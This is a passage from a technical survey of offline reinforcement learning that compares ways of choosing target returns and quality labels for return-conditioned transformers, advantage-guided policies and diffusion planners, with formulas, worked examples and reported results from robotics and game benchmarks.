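A network rarely gives an impossible return a probability of exactly zero, and a strong tilt magnifies small errors. Suppose a game's logged returns are all close to 20, but the model puts 1% of its probability on 80 because such returns are common in other games. Moving from 20 to 80 covers half of the range, so the tilt multiplies the odds of 80 over 20 by $e^5$, or about 148. The program then requests 80 about 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues discard the least likely returns when sampling, but this helps only if it happens before the tilt, because afterwards 80 is no longer unlikely.

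Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found this problem in the released model. In two games that they plotted, it could select targets between 60 and 100 although no logged episode had such a return. Their remedy leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces the formula for the target:

$$\log P(R) = \log \frac{n_{\text{expert}}(R)}{N(R)} + \frac{1}{\alpha} \log P_{\text{model}}(R) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \log \frac{N(R)}{N_{\text{total}}} + \text{constant}$$

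$N(R)$ is the number of the game's logged episodes with return $R$, and $n_{\text{expert}}(R)$ is the number of those from the last 10% of the agent's training, which Tatematsu and Wachi treat as expert play. The first term therefore replaces the exponential tilt with the proportion of expert episodes at each return, calculated separately for each game.

The other two terms correct the model's predictions. During the first 20 steps, the program compares the predicted returns with those in the log using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It sets $\alpha$ to 1 plus this divergence. If the distributions match, $\alpha$ is 1 and the model's prediction gets full weight. If the divergence is 3, $\alpha$ is 4, so the prediction gets a weight of one quarter and the log's frequencies get three quarters.

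Tatematsu and Wachi tested the method on 39 of the games, running 50 episodes of each. The last two columns show the number of games in which the score changed by more than 10%.

| Choice of target | Aggregate score (human = 1) | Games better | Games worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tilt | 1.35 | | |
| Expert proportions only | 1.61 | 12 | 9 |
| Corrected predictions only | 1.37 | 8 | 12 |
| Both | 1.73 | 14 | 4 |

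All four rows use the same network, so the 28% improvement comes entirely from requesting different returns. The largest clear gain was on Krull, where the score rose from 1.0 to 6.3. On Frostbite, the score fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

The method aims for the highest return that an expert plausibly achieved. It assumes that an agent's last episodes were good, so it needs a chronological log from an agent that improved. Its counts also cover whole-episode returns, so they do not show which returns are still possible late in a game. Only the model's own prediction contains that information, and the correction gives that prediction less weight.

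### Requesting a quantile

A return that is excellent in one situation may be ordinary in another. In *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore specify a quantile of the return instead of a fixed value. Their system decides whether LinkedIn should notify a user with a push message, with a badge on the app's icon, or not at all. The rewards include predicted clicks and actual visits, with a penalty for sending too many notifications.

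Subtracting rewards from an initial target does not work here, because a click may come long after the next decision. Episodes also have no natural end, so Ocejo and colleagues define the return-to-go as the discounted reward over a fixed period ahead. The network learns to predict quantiles of this return from the user's situation. For example, the 70th percentile is the value that 70% of returns in similar situations fall below.

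The training loss for a quantile $q$ is $q$ for every unit by which the prediction is too low and $1-q$ for every unit by which it is too high. If a fraction $F$ of the returns are below the prediction, raising it slightly reduces the loss on the returns above at a rate of $q(1-F)$ and increases the loss on those below at a rate of $(1-q)F$. These rates are equal when $F = q$, so the best prediction is the quantile itself. The network learns several quantiles for each type of reward, and the program interpolates if the operator asks for one in between.

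Ocejo and colleagues ran week-long experiments, each on 2% of users, and compared the results with an existing system that used CQL. They also measured the separate effect of each change:

| Change | Visits to the platform | Notifications sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, against CQL | +0.72% | −1.68% | no significant change |
| Basic Decision Transformer with fixed targets | +0.51% | −0.31% | −0.66% |
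| Adding predicted quantiles | no significant change | −1.18% | +0.43% |
| Adding a longer history | +0.21% | −0.19% | no significant change |

The basic version's fixed targets were already 70th percentiles, but each covered a whole group of users. Predicting the percentile for each situation let the system send fewer, more relevant notifications without losing visits. The increase in visits came from the other changes. The basic version also used far more information about each user than the CQL system. Ocejo and colleagues had tried giving CQL this extra information, but its training became unstable.

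The operator can also use the quantile as a control. In a series of live tests, raising the requested quantile for clicks consistently raised the click rate. A moderately high quantile targets a better result than usual for the user's situation, but not the best ever recorded. This is sensible where returns depend partly on chance, since the highest ones are often due to luck.

### Predicting the highest logged return

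Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinformer*, trained a transformer to predict the highest return-to-go in the data for the present situation. Their method uses expectile regression, which resembles ordinary regression on squared errors but penalises underestimates more than overestimates. For a logged return $g$ and a prediction $\hat g$, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} m\,(g - \hat g)^2 & \text{if } g \ge \hat g \\ (1-m)\,(g - \hat g)^2 & \text{if } g < \hat g \end{cases}$$

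With $m = 0.5$, underestimates and overestimates count equally, and the best prediction is the mean. With $m = 0.99$, an underestimate is weighted 99 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size.

To see where the best prediction lies, consider all the logged returns $g_i$ from one state. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

$$m \sum_{g_i > \hat g} (g_i - \hat g) \;=\; (1-m) \sum_{g_i < \hat g} (\hat g - g_i)$$

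As $m$ approaches 1, the factor $1-m$ on the right approaches zero. The sum on the left must then also approach zero, so $\hat g$ must rise until no logged return is noticeably above it. It cannot exceed the highest logged return, because lowering it to that return would then reduce every error. In the limit, $\hat g$ equals the highest return logged from that state.

The table applies this to the earlier returns of 0, 0.5 and 1, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

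| $m$ | Best prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.175 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 |

For $m = 0.99$, the balance is $0.99 \times 0.05(1 - \hat g) = 0.01\,[0.70\,\hat g + 0.25(\hat g - 0.5)]$, which gives 0.86.

The prediction gets closer to the maximum when the maximum is more common. If one episode in 2,000 returned 1 and all the others returned 0, $m = 0.99$ would give a prediction of only about 0.05. This offers some protection against a single lucky episode. But the prediction can fall between the returns that occur in the data. No episode in the earlier example returned 0.86, so a model given this target has to interpolate. That is usually safer than extrapolating, but the model still hasn't been trained on that target.

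At each step, Reinformer predicts the highest return from the current state and recent history, then predicts an action conditioned on that return. It sets each new target without using the rewards already received. R²CSL uses the same kind of target, so Reinformer can also join parts of different trajectories. It shares R²CSL's weaknesses too, and may miss a good route that begins badly or credit an action for a high return that was due to luck.

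Reinformer averaged 78.8 on the nine locomotion datasets, against 74.7 for Decision Transformer and 77.6 for CQL. Its lead was much larger on Maze2d, where the task is to move a point through a maze and stitching matters more. It averaged 63.4 there, against 28.5 for Decision Transformer and 46.2 for IQL.

AntMaze remained difficult for Reinformer, which scored 13.2 and 10.6 on the two medium-sized datasets, while Decision Transformer scored less than 1 and IQL scored 78.5 and 83.5. These are the best scores during training rather than the final ones, so they overstate every method's performance. To isolate the effect of the target, Zhuang and colleagues ran the same kind of model with the dataset maximum as a fixed target. Predicting the target instead raised scores by 19% on the small mazes and 70% on the medium-sized ones, although the 70% gain was only a few points because the scores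 were so low.

The proof that Reinformer cannot predict more than the highest logged return applies to a perfectly trained predictor, and a real network can still overshoot. With $m = 0.999$, Reinformer overestimated its return on HalfCheetah medium, and its predictions did not fall to zero by the end of the episode. Scores generally improved as $m$ increased but could drop at 0.999, which Zhuang and colleagues think may be due to overfitting to a few extreme returns. So $m$ has to be high, but not as high as the theory suggests. (Elastic Decision Transformer uses the same loss to decide how much history to keep.)

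### Training more on high returns

Even a good rule for choosing targets may pick a bad one, so it helps to have a model that tolerates bad targets. To make a model more tolerant of them, Nguyen and colleagues increased the share of good trajectories in training and added examples with returns beyond those in the data.

To do the first, they divide the range of returns into 20 bins. Training then draws a bin at random, followed by a trajectory from that bin. The probability of drawing bin $b$ is

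$$P(b) \propto \frac{f_b}{f_b + \lambda}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{r_{\max} - \bar r_b}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $f_b$ is the share of trajectories in the bin, $\bar r_b$ is their average return and $r_{\max}$ is the highest return in the log. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and $\kappa$ to the difference between the highest return and the 90th percentile.

The exponential favours high returns. The first factor is close to 1 for any bin with much more than 1% of the data, so a large number of poor trajectories no longer dominates training. For a bin with far less than 1%, the factor shrinks with the bin, which keeps a handful of trajectories from taking over. Here is a simplified case with three bins and $\kappa = 1{,}000$:

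| Average return | Share of the log | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 13.9% |
| 2,000 | 9% | 34.3% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 51.8% |

With unlimited data and a perfect network, this weighting would make no difference to the first action of an episode. All trajectories with the same return have the same weight, so the proportion of them that began with each action does not change. Weighting helps by making a real network more accurate at high returns, where it would otherwise have few examples. It does not provide any examples beyond the highest logged return.

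### Training on returns beyond the data

The second change, which Nguyen and colleagues call a conservative regulariser, adds training examples with inflated returns. It takes trajectories whose return is above the 95th percentile and adds a positive random amount to their returns-to-go, enough to bring the initial return to at least the dataset maximum. The recorded actions stay the same, and the network learns to predict them from the inflated returns as well as from the true ones.

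Suppose the highest return in a log is 3,000 and a good trajectory earned 2,900. With Nguyen and colleagues' settings, the added amount is between 100 and about 3,560, so the trajectory also appears in training with initial returns from 3,000 to about 6,460. The network learns to do what the good trajectory did for any of these returns, so raising the target within this range should change its behavior little.

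The regulariser also helps when an agent falls behind its target. RvS conditions on the average reward still needed per step, and the added amount stays constant, so it raises this average more as fewer steps remain. With 100 steps left, adding 3,000 raises the required average by 30 per step. The training data therefore include the very high averages that would otherwise be out of distribution late in a bad episode.

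This may explain why the method works on HalfCheetah medium, where the expert's return exceeds the highest return in the data by more than 3,560. The expert earns about 12 per step and the logged robot about 5. RvS does not receive the timestep, so it can learn how to respond to a target of 12 at the start of an episode from an inflated average of 12 in the second half of one.

Nguyen and colleagues requested the expert's return on all nine locomotion datasets. They also tried the regulariser with hard filtering, which keeps only the best 10% of trajectories:

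| Training of RvS | Average over nine datasets | HalfCheetah medium | Walker2d medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 16.2 | 54.0 |
| Weighting | 61.7 | 4.0 | 61.2 |
| Regulariser | 73.1 | 40.7 | 62.0 |
| Weighting and regulariser | 76.5 | 42.2 | 72.8 |
| Best 10% only | 56.5 | 1.4 | 47.1 |
| Best 10% and regulariser | 71.8 | 36.2 | 53.9 |

Together the two changes raised RvS's average score from 64.6 to 76.5. About 70% of the gain came from HalfCheetah, where the original model had collapsed. The new average, reached without tuning the target, is also higher than the 71.7 that Emmons and colleagues got by tuning it for each task.

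Weighting alone lowered the average score because the model still failed on target returns beyond the data. More surprisingly, RvS trained on the best 10% of trajectories scored only 56.5 when conditioned on the expert's return, while plain cloning of the same trajectories, with no return input, averages 74.0. The trajectories were good enough, so the lower score came from a return input that the network could not use properly.

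The full method scores slightly higher than filtered cloning, 76.5 against 74.0, mainly because of the medium-replay datasets, where it scores 67.0 against 59.7. The best tenth of trajectories in those datasets still vary widely in quality, so a return label remains useful.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied their method to Decision Transformer, raising Decision Transformer's average from 66.7 to 71.9. It had less to gain because it was already stable at high targets. The largest gain was on Hopper medium-replay, from 56.4 to 76.9. On Walker2d medium-expert, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 21.3 points to 0.8.

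On the three Walker2d datasets, none of the four targets tested was always best for the original RvS: 0.8 and 1 times the dataset maximum, and 1 and 2 times the expert's return. With both changes, RvS conditioned on the expert's return matched or beat the original's best result from any of the four.

A simpler alternative is to cap the requested return at the highest return in the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues object that this rules out doing better than the data, whereas their regulariser only discourages it. They report scores on Qbert and Seaquest far above the best logged return as evidence that improvement is still possible. This evidence is weak, because plain behaviour cloning also scores far above the best logged return in those games.

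The two changes solve different problems, as the AntMaze results show most clearly. Every return there is 0 or 1, so a request for 1 is always within the range of the data, and the regulariser made almost no difference (18.2 against 18.3). Successful trajectories were rare, so weighting helped, raising the average success rate to 29.2%. On the four Atari games, the two changes together raised RvS's score from 50.6 to 87.1, still below Decision Transformer's 97.9.

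The regulariser needs to be applied only to good trajectories. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to all trajectories, or to the better half, results on Walker2d medium-replay were poor. The network learned to produce mediocre behaviour when conditioned on very high returns. Giving the regulariser ten times its usual weight also worsened results.

### Delivering the requested return

Nguyen and colleagues want a model that does as well as it can when the requested return is too high. Someone who wants a game opponent of a certain strength instead needs the achieved return to match the request, even when the request is low. Tanaka and colleagues add other uses for this matching, such as simulating agents of different abilities and animating figures that walk or run depending on the target.

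Their Return-Aligned Decision Transformer is designed to achieve the requested return. They found that Decision Transformer gives little attention to its return tokens, so they process returns separately from states and actions, then combine the two using components that strengthen the returns' influence on the output. One is an attention layer that covers only the returns. Because attention weights add up to 1, all the weight goes to returns. The other rescales and shifts each state or action token by amounts that depend on the return at the same step, much as DDT later did with the transformer's output.

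Tanaka and colleagues tested seven evenly spaced targets between roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each dataset. They scaled returns so that the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100, then measured the average distance between requested and achieved returns. The table averages their results over four robots, the usual three and Ant.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer's error | Return-Aligned version's error |
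|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

Errors fell most on medium-replay, where returns vary most, and barely changed on HalfCheetah medium (36.9 to 36.3). A different architecture cannot help much if the data contain little variation in returns. Errors also fell on all four Atari games, including from 42.5 to 21.0 on Seaquest.

Tanaka and colleagues removed one component at a time and found that removing the rescaling increased the error more than removing the separate attention layer. On Ant, the error was 42% of Decision Transformer's without the rescaling, 19% without the attention layer, and 15% with both components.

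The new model followed low targets accurately without any loss in its best performance. On Hopper medium it scored 93.7, against 67.6 in the published results for Decision Transformer. But all seven targets in the alignment test were within the range of the data. A model that responds more strongly to its target may be less stable outside that range, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues combined the state and return into one token. Their regulariser might help, since it changes only the training examples, but using it would mean no longer trying to match targets above the range of the data.

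Matching the target in an unpredictable environment requires knowing what an action returns on average. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned value function, or critic, for this. They first train the critic to predict the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the return after each action. They then train a Decision Transformer with a loss that has two parts:

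$$\text{loss} = (\text{predicted action} - \text{logged action})^2 + \alpha\, L_\tau\!\left(\frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

$L_\tau$ is the same kind of asymmetric squared error that Reinformer uses. If $\tau$ is 0.9, it penalizes an expected return below the target $R$ nine times as heavily as one above it by the same amount. This pushes the expected return toward the target or slightly above it. The first part of the loss keeps actions close to those in the log, because the critic may overestimate actions it has not seen. $\alpha$ increases gradually from zero during training.

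Wang and colleagues explain the idea with two actions. The first returns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while the second always returns 10. A return-conditioned model given a target return of 100 picks the first. The critic's mean returns for the two actions are 1 and 10, so an agent that compares these means with the target would pick the second.

Dividing by $\sigma$ can undo this. The risky action's returns have a standard deviation of about 10, so its mean is about 10 standard deviations below the target. The safe action's returns have almost no spread, so its gap of 90 is far more standard deviations. As written, the critic's part of the loss is therefore lower for the risky action. In Wang and colleagues' test with two random actions, their method came close to the best possible result. But that test could not reveal the problem, because one action succeeded with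 probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, which gives both the same standard deviation.

A method can use a value function to seek high returns or to match a requested return. QT favours actions with the highest estimated values, while Q-guided alignment favours actions whose estimated values are close to the remaining target. Q-guided alignment can be applied during training, by penalising the difference between the estimate and the target. It can also be applied while the agent is running. The model then generates several candidate actions, the value function estimates the return after each, and the agent takes the one whose estimate is closest to the target.

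For example, suppose the remaining target is 60 and three candidates have estimated returns of 45, 58 and 72. A method that aims for the highest return picks the third, and one that aims for the requested return picks the second. With a remaining target of 500, both pick the third, so checking the candidates also limits the damage from an excessive request. Checking doesn't help if all the candidates are bad, which may happen if the model generated them while conditioned on 500. The program can avoid this by generating candidates with an attainable target and using the user's request only to choose among them.

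## Conditioning on relative quality instead of a return

A user who requests a specific return has to know what is attainable from the current state. An alternative is to label each logged action "better" or "worse" by comparing it with what the behaviour policy usually achieves from the same state. The model learns from actions with both labels, and the user always requests "better".

The comparison uses the advantage,

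$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ are the values of the action and the state under the behaviour policy. In the earlier log of 100 episodes, going left returned 2.5 on average, going right returned 6, and the average over all episodes was 3.2. Left therefore has an advantage of −0.7 and right has +2.8. If the user requests "better", the model always goes right, whereas a request for a return of 4 made it go left two thirds of the time.

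The method has five steps:

1. Fit a value function to the log.
2. Use it to compute the advantage of each logged action.
3. Label an action "better" if its advantage reaches some threshold, such as zero, and "worse" otherwise.
4. Train a policy to predict the logged action from the state and the label.
5. At use, supply the label "better" at every step.

In any state, the average advantage of the actions, weighted by how often the behaviour policy takes each one, is zero, so at least one action it takes must have an advantage of zero or more. With correct values, unlimited data and a threshold of zero, every state the log covers therefore has an action labelled "better" in the training data. The request also never needs updating, because some actions are still better than others even after a bad start.

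The second step has to average over many outcomes. If it instead compared each episode's own return with the overall average of 3.2, it would label the 20 left episodes that returned 4 "better", along with all 20 right episodes, and the model would go right only half the time.

### Bringing learned values into the labels

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, kept the return as the label but corrected it with a value function. They trained CQL on the log, then worked backwards through each trajectory:

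$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t,\ V(s_t)\big)$$

CQL's estimates tend to be low, so if the logged return-to-go is below the estimate, the episode probably went worse than necessary from that point. The estimate then replaces the logged return-to-go. R²CSL later used a rule of the same form, with the best return in the log instead of a learned value.

In the earlier example, two episodes share a middle state. The first earns 5 before that state and 1 after it, and the second earns 1 before and 4 after. If the value function gives 4 at the middle state, the first episode's label at the start rises from 6 to 9, so a target of 9, which was out-of-distribution, now has a training example. After the agent earns 5, the remaining target of 4 matches what the second episode earns after the middle state.

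Yamagata and colleagues tested this on mazes that require stitching, with a reward only at the goal:

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | With relabelling | With discounted relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

The last column corrects a mismatch between CQL's value estimates, which discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, and the logged returns, which were not discounted. A reward 200 steps away counted for only 13% of its full value in the estimates, so they seldom exceeded the logged returns and the relabelling had little effect. Discounting both brought the results roughly level with CQL's, although the large maze needed a different discount.

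Errors in the values carry over into the labels. On Walker2d medium-replay with delayed rewards, CQL overestimated the value of many states, and relabelling lowered the score from 51.6 to 29.6. Making CQL much more conservative raised the score to 46.9. Both averages varied widely between seeds, but Yamagata and colleagues confirmed that the values were too high. The user also still has to choose a target return.

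*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the return with the advantage. Its transformer receives the advantage as a number, which creates a smaller version of the out-of-distribution problem, since an advantage of +5 may be common in one state and absent from another. ACT therefore trains a second network to predict the highest advantage in the data for each state, using expectile regression as Reinformer does for returns, and conditions the transformer on that prediction. Conditioning on the same positive advantage in every state worked on HalfCheetah medium but did much worse than using the predictor on Hopper medium.

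Gao and colleagues' method averaged 79.6 on the nine locomotion datasets, against 72.2 for Decision Transformer and 76.9 for IQL. In the game 2048, where luck hurts Decision Transformer's performance, it learned to make the 128 tile every time and did better than ESPER. Advantages also work with incomplete logs, because a value function can score a single step, whereas a return-to-go requires the rest of the episode. Decision Transformer got much worse when its training trajectories were cut into pieces.

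Delayed rewards were harder for ACT. On four datasets that gave the whole return at the end of the episode, it averaged 81.7, compared with 88.0 for Decision Transformer and 62.7 for IQL. Gao and colleagues also had to calculate the advantage differently for these tasks. For the game 2048 they used $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which averages over luck but relies entirely on learned values. Those values are poor when rewards are delayed, so they instead subtracted $V(s)$ from the return each episode achieved, which makes the result depend on luck again. Neither calculation would suit a task with both delayed rewards and a lot of luck.

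### Why requesting "better" improves the policy

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, give a general account of what these labels do. They write the new policy as a product:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\, f\big(A(s,a)\big)$$

The behaviour policy $\beta$ is the prior. The optimality factor $f$ can be any bounded, non-negative function that never decreases as the advantage rises. For the label "better" with a threshold of zero, $f$ is 1 if the advantage is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

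They proved that any such policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. In a given state, the average value of the new policy's action is

$$\frac{E_\beta[Q f]}{E_\beta[f]} = V(s) + \frac{\text{Cov}_\beta(Q, f)}{E_\beta[f]}$$

so it is enough to show that the covariance between $Q$ and $f$ cannot be negative. Draw two actions at random from the prior. The one with the higher $Q$ has an optimality factor at least as large as the other's, so $(Q_1 - Q_2)(f_1 - f_2)$ is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance.

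Taking one action from the new policy and then switching back to the old one is therefore at least as good as following the old one throughout. The same is true at every later state, so following the new policy for the whole episode is also at least as good.

### Guidance as an exponent

One can strengthen the preference for good actions by raising the optimality factor to a power $w$:

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\, f\big(A(s,a)\big)^w$$

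Suppose that the behaviour policy takes two actions equally often, and that their optimality factors are 0.6 and 0.3:

| Exponent $w$ | Action with factor 0.6 | Action with factor 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The odds are $2^w$ to 1, because 0.6 is twice 0.3. A third action that the behaviour policy never takes would have zero probability for every exponent, even with an optimality factor of 0.9, but this is certain only if the model is exact.

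By Bayes' rule, the optimality factor is proportional to the ratio between the action's probability with the label and without it. The policy can therefore be written as

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s) \left(\frac{\beta(a \mid s, \text{better})}{\beta(a \mid s)}\right)^w$$

For a model that generates actions by denoising, classifier-free guidance is meant to sample from this distribution. It amplifies the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, and the guidance weight is the exponent. One network can learn both predictions if the label is sometimes left out during training, as Frans and colleagues did for 10% of examples. The user can then change the weight without retraining.

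They also state that a higher weight never lowers the return. This is correct for a single decision, but their proof for whole episodes has a gap. The advantages measure the effect of the current action when the behaviour policy chooses all later actions, whereas a guided policy changes the later actions too.

A small example shows how the claim can fail. Action A ends the episode with a return of 2. Action B leads to a second choice between 10 and nothing. The behaviour policy takes A and B equally often, but after B it picks the 10 only a tenth of the time, so B is worth 1 on average and A looks better. With $f = e^A$, the results are:

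| Guidance weight | Probability of A | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.4 |

At a weight of 1, the policy almost always picks the 10 at the second choice, so B is worth nearly 10. But the advantages still reflect the old behaviour, so a higher weight pushes the agent further towards A. All the guided policies beat the behaviour policy, as the first theorem guarantees.

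### Results with and without a value function

Frans and colleagues compared guidance with advantage-weighted regression, a form of behaviour cloning that gives each logged action a weight of $e^{A/\text{temperature}}$. A few actions with very large weights can dominate its training, whereas training with labels gives all actions equal weight. Frans and colleagues used the same value function for both methods and chose the guidance weight or temperature separately for each task.

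The guided policy scored higher on eight of nine tasks with data from an exploring agent. In a task where a two-legged robot had to stand, for example, it scored 782 against 603. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, it scored higher on four, lower on four and the same on one. The two largest gains among these nine were in point mazes, where success rose from 70% to 100% and from 3% to 57%. The chosen weight in both mazes was 1, so these gains came from the label itself, not from extra guidance.

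In theory, extra guidance should not help with a label of this kind, because the optimality factor is either 0 or 1 and raising it to a positive power changes nothing. Any gain at higher guidance weights must come from approximations in the network or the denoising. On the exploration data, these gains were substantial, with chosen weights between 3 and 30.

The theory fits goal-reaching tasks better. In these tasks, the label is a place or arrangement that the agent later reached, and the optimality factor is the probability of reaching it after each action. This probability varies smoothly, and the method requires no value function. Guidance with a weight of 3 on every task beat the same kind of model with a weight of 1 on 17 of 24 tasks and did worse on three. In the largest point maze, success rose from 4% to 30%. Performance generally increased with the weight but sometimes fell at high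 values, which Frans and colleagues attribute to the policy moving too far from the data.

### Quality labels in language models

Researchers used quality labels to train language models before they used them on a large scale to train robots. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using preference scores during pretraining. Conditional training, in which the model learns the distribution of text given its score, gave the best trade-off between desirable output and general ability.

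*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains the procedure. A reward function scores each sentence or line of the training documents. Those that reach a threshold get a "good" marker in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" one. To generate text, the program starts with the "good" marker and prevents the model from producing the "bad" one. The experiments covered toxic language, personal information and the style of Python code.

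The markers also made ordinary text, which has no markers, out-of-distribution for the model. This may explain why the model lost some general capability by one measure, though Korbak and colleagues found that it kept its performance on downstream tasks.

SteerLM, which Nvidia researchers introduced later in 2023, used several graded attributes such as helpfulness and humour, so a user could set the level of each.

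### Advantage labels on real robots

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied advantage labels to a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for two robot arms. It had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and the aim was to improve it by having it practice folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.

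Each step gives a reward of −1 until the task succeeds, and failure adds a large penalty. The value of an attempt that will succeed is therefore minus the number of steps left. The advantage is the total reward over the next 50 steps, plus the value after them, minus the value now. Suppose the value network predicts 400 more steps now and 330 after the next 50. The advantage is $-50 - 330 + 400 = 20$, so the robot gained 20 steps compared with its usual pace.

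The program adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. Amin and colleagues set the advantage threshold for each task so that about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive, and later about 40% of the robot's own attempts. For folding T-shirts and shorts, only about 10% counted as positive, because training on good demonstrations had made the robot reliable but slow. When a person took over to correct the robot, the correction always counted as positive.

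After each round of practice, they retrained the value network and the policy on all the data for the task. Successes per hour more than doubled for espresso and varied laundry, and the failure rate roughly halved, compared with a version that had learned the task only from demonstrations. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

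The labels, new data and human corrections all contributed to the main results, and two further experiments help separate their effects. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds without corrections increased successes per hour by 50%. On the same task and data, advantage-weighted regression and PPO, a standard online algorithm, achieved far fewer successes per hour than training with the labels did.

Other groups have begun to test the method. *WCM* (2026) uses it on a smaller robot arm, with advantages from a different value model. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares an open-source reproduction of the labelling step with its own method, which creates difficult situations and records how people recover from them, and concludes that neither method is consistently better.

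Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), uses more detailed labels. It is a single general model trained on data that included failures and the practice attempts of the earlier specialised models. People rated the quality of episodes from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and a third label gave each episode's length. When the model is used, the labels are set to a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a length at the 15th percentile for the task.

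The general model matched the specialists, and had more successes per hour than they did on varied laundry and box assembly. A version without the labels did worse on every task in that comparison, especially in speed, so the labels helped the model learn from data of mixed quality.

Conditioning on the length label means requesting a specific amount, as conditioning on a return does. With the reward Amin and colleagues used, the return of a successful episode is minus its length, so requesting a short episode is the same as requesting a high return. The request stays within the data because about 15% of the recorded episodes were no longer than the requested length.

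### How much of the out-of-distribution problem remains

The label "better" is much less likely to be missing from the data than a high return, but it can still be rare. If the behaviour policy takes an action with an advantage of +99 once in 100 times in some state, and all its other actions there have an advantage of −1, only 1% of the examples from that state are "better". A threshold above zero can remove the label from some states altogether. When only 10% of the data are labelled "better", some routine states may have no logged action that passes the threshold, and the model's response to the label there depends on how it generalises from other states.

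Errors in the value function are a more serious concern. If it overrates an action, conditioning on the label "better" stays within the training data but produces the wrong behaviour. Q-learning may overrate untried actions. Scoring only logged actions avoids this, but those scores can still be wrong. Frans and colleagues take the value function as given and leave open how to train it.

Even if the values are perfect, "better" means better than the behaviour policy, which may be far from optimal. In the example with actions A and B, labelling with a threshold of zero makes the agent choose A every time and earn 2. A policy conditioned on a return of 10 would choose B and earn 10, because one in 20 logged episodes did this and the environment is deterministic. Gao and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting values closer to those of the best logged actions, and Amin and colleagues reduce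 it by repeating the process with new data.

A user also gives up control over the exact amount, and even a scale from 1 to 5 offers only a few levels. Exact amounts matter most when the user must stay within a limit. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models that receive both a target return and a target total cost, such as a limit on safety violations. They proved a bound on the error with the same form as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem, but coverage is now the probability of achieving both targets together. That probability may be low even when each target is common on its own. A request for high quality, high speed and no mistakes could have the same problem.

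Strong guidance can take the model outside the data even when the label is common. Suppose the logged torques in some state follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network has learned a bell curve with mean 0.5 and the same spread for the torques labelled "better". Guidance with weight $w$ then produces a bell curve with mean $0.5w$. At a weight of 3 the mean is 1.5, which is still within the data. At a weight of 10 the mean is 5, and a log of a million steps from that state would probably contain no torque that large. The network has extrapolated beyond the data, much as RvS may do when its target return is too high.

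Amin and colleagues found that high guidance weights pushed actions towards the edge of what the model had learned and could make the robot's movements too aggressive. They relied mainly on the threshold during training, and when they added guidance, they used moderate weights, for example between 1.5 and 2.5. Ai and colleagues used weights equivalent to 2.3 to 3.2 on the same scale.

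## Building a diffusion planner and giving it a return

A return-conditioned transformer chooses one action at a time, whereas a diffusion planner first generates a plan, often 30 to 100 steps long, and then acts on the beginning of it. The return can shape the plan in two ways. A separate return predictor can push the plan towards higher returns as the model generates it, or the model can take the return as an input, as Decision Transformer does. The standard example of the first design is Diffuser, and that of the second is Decision Diffuser, both from 2022.

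### Learning to remove noise

Diffusion models became known for generating images. Training takes a clean example, in this case a piece of a logged trajectory written as a list of numbers $x^0$, and mixes it with random noise:

$$x^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\; x^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\; \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of the same length, with each entry drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise level $k$ runs from 1 to $K$, and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k$ rises. The table follows one number, a joint angle with a logged value of 0.8 and a random draw of −0.5.

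| $\bar\alpha_k$ | Part from the log | Part from the noise | Noisy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.796 | −0.050 | 0.746 |
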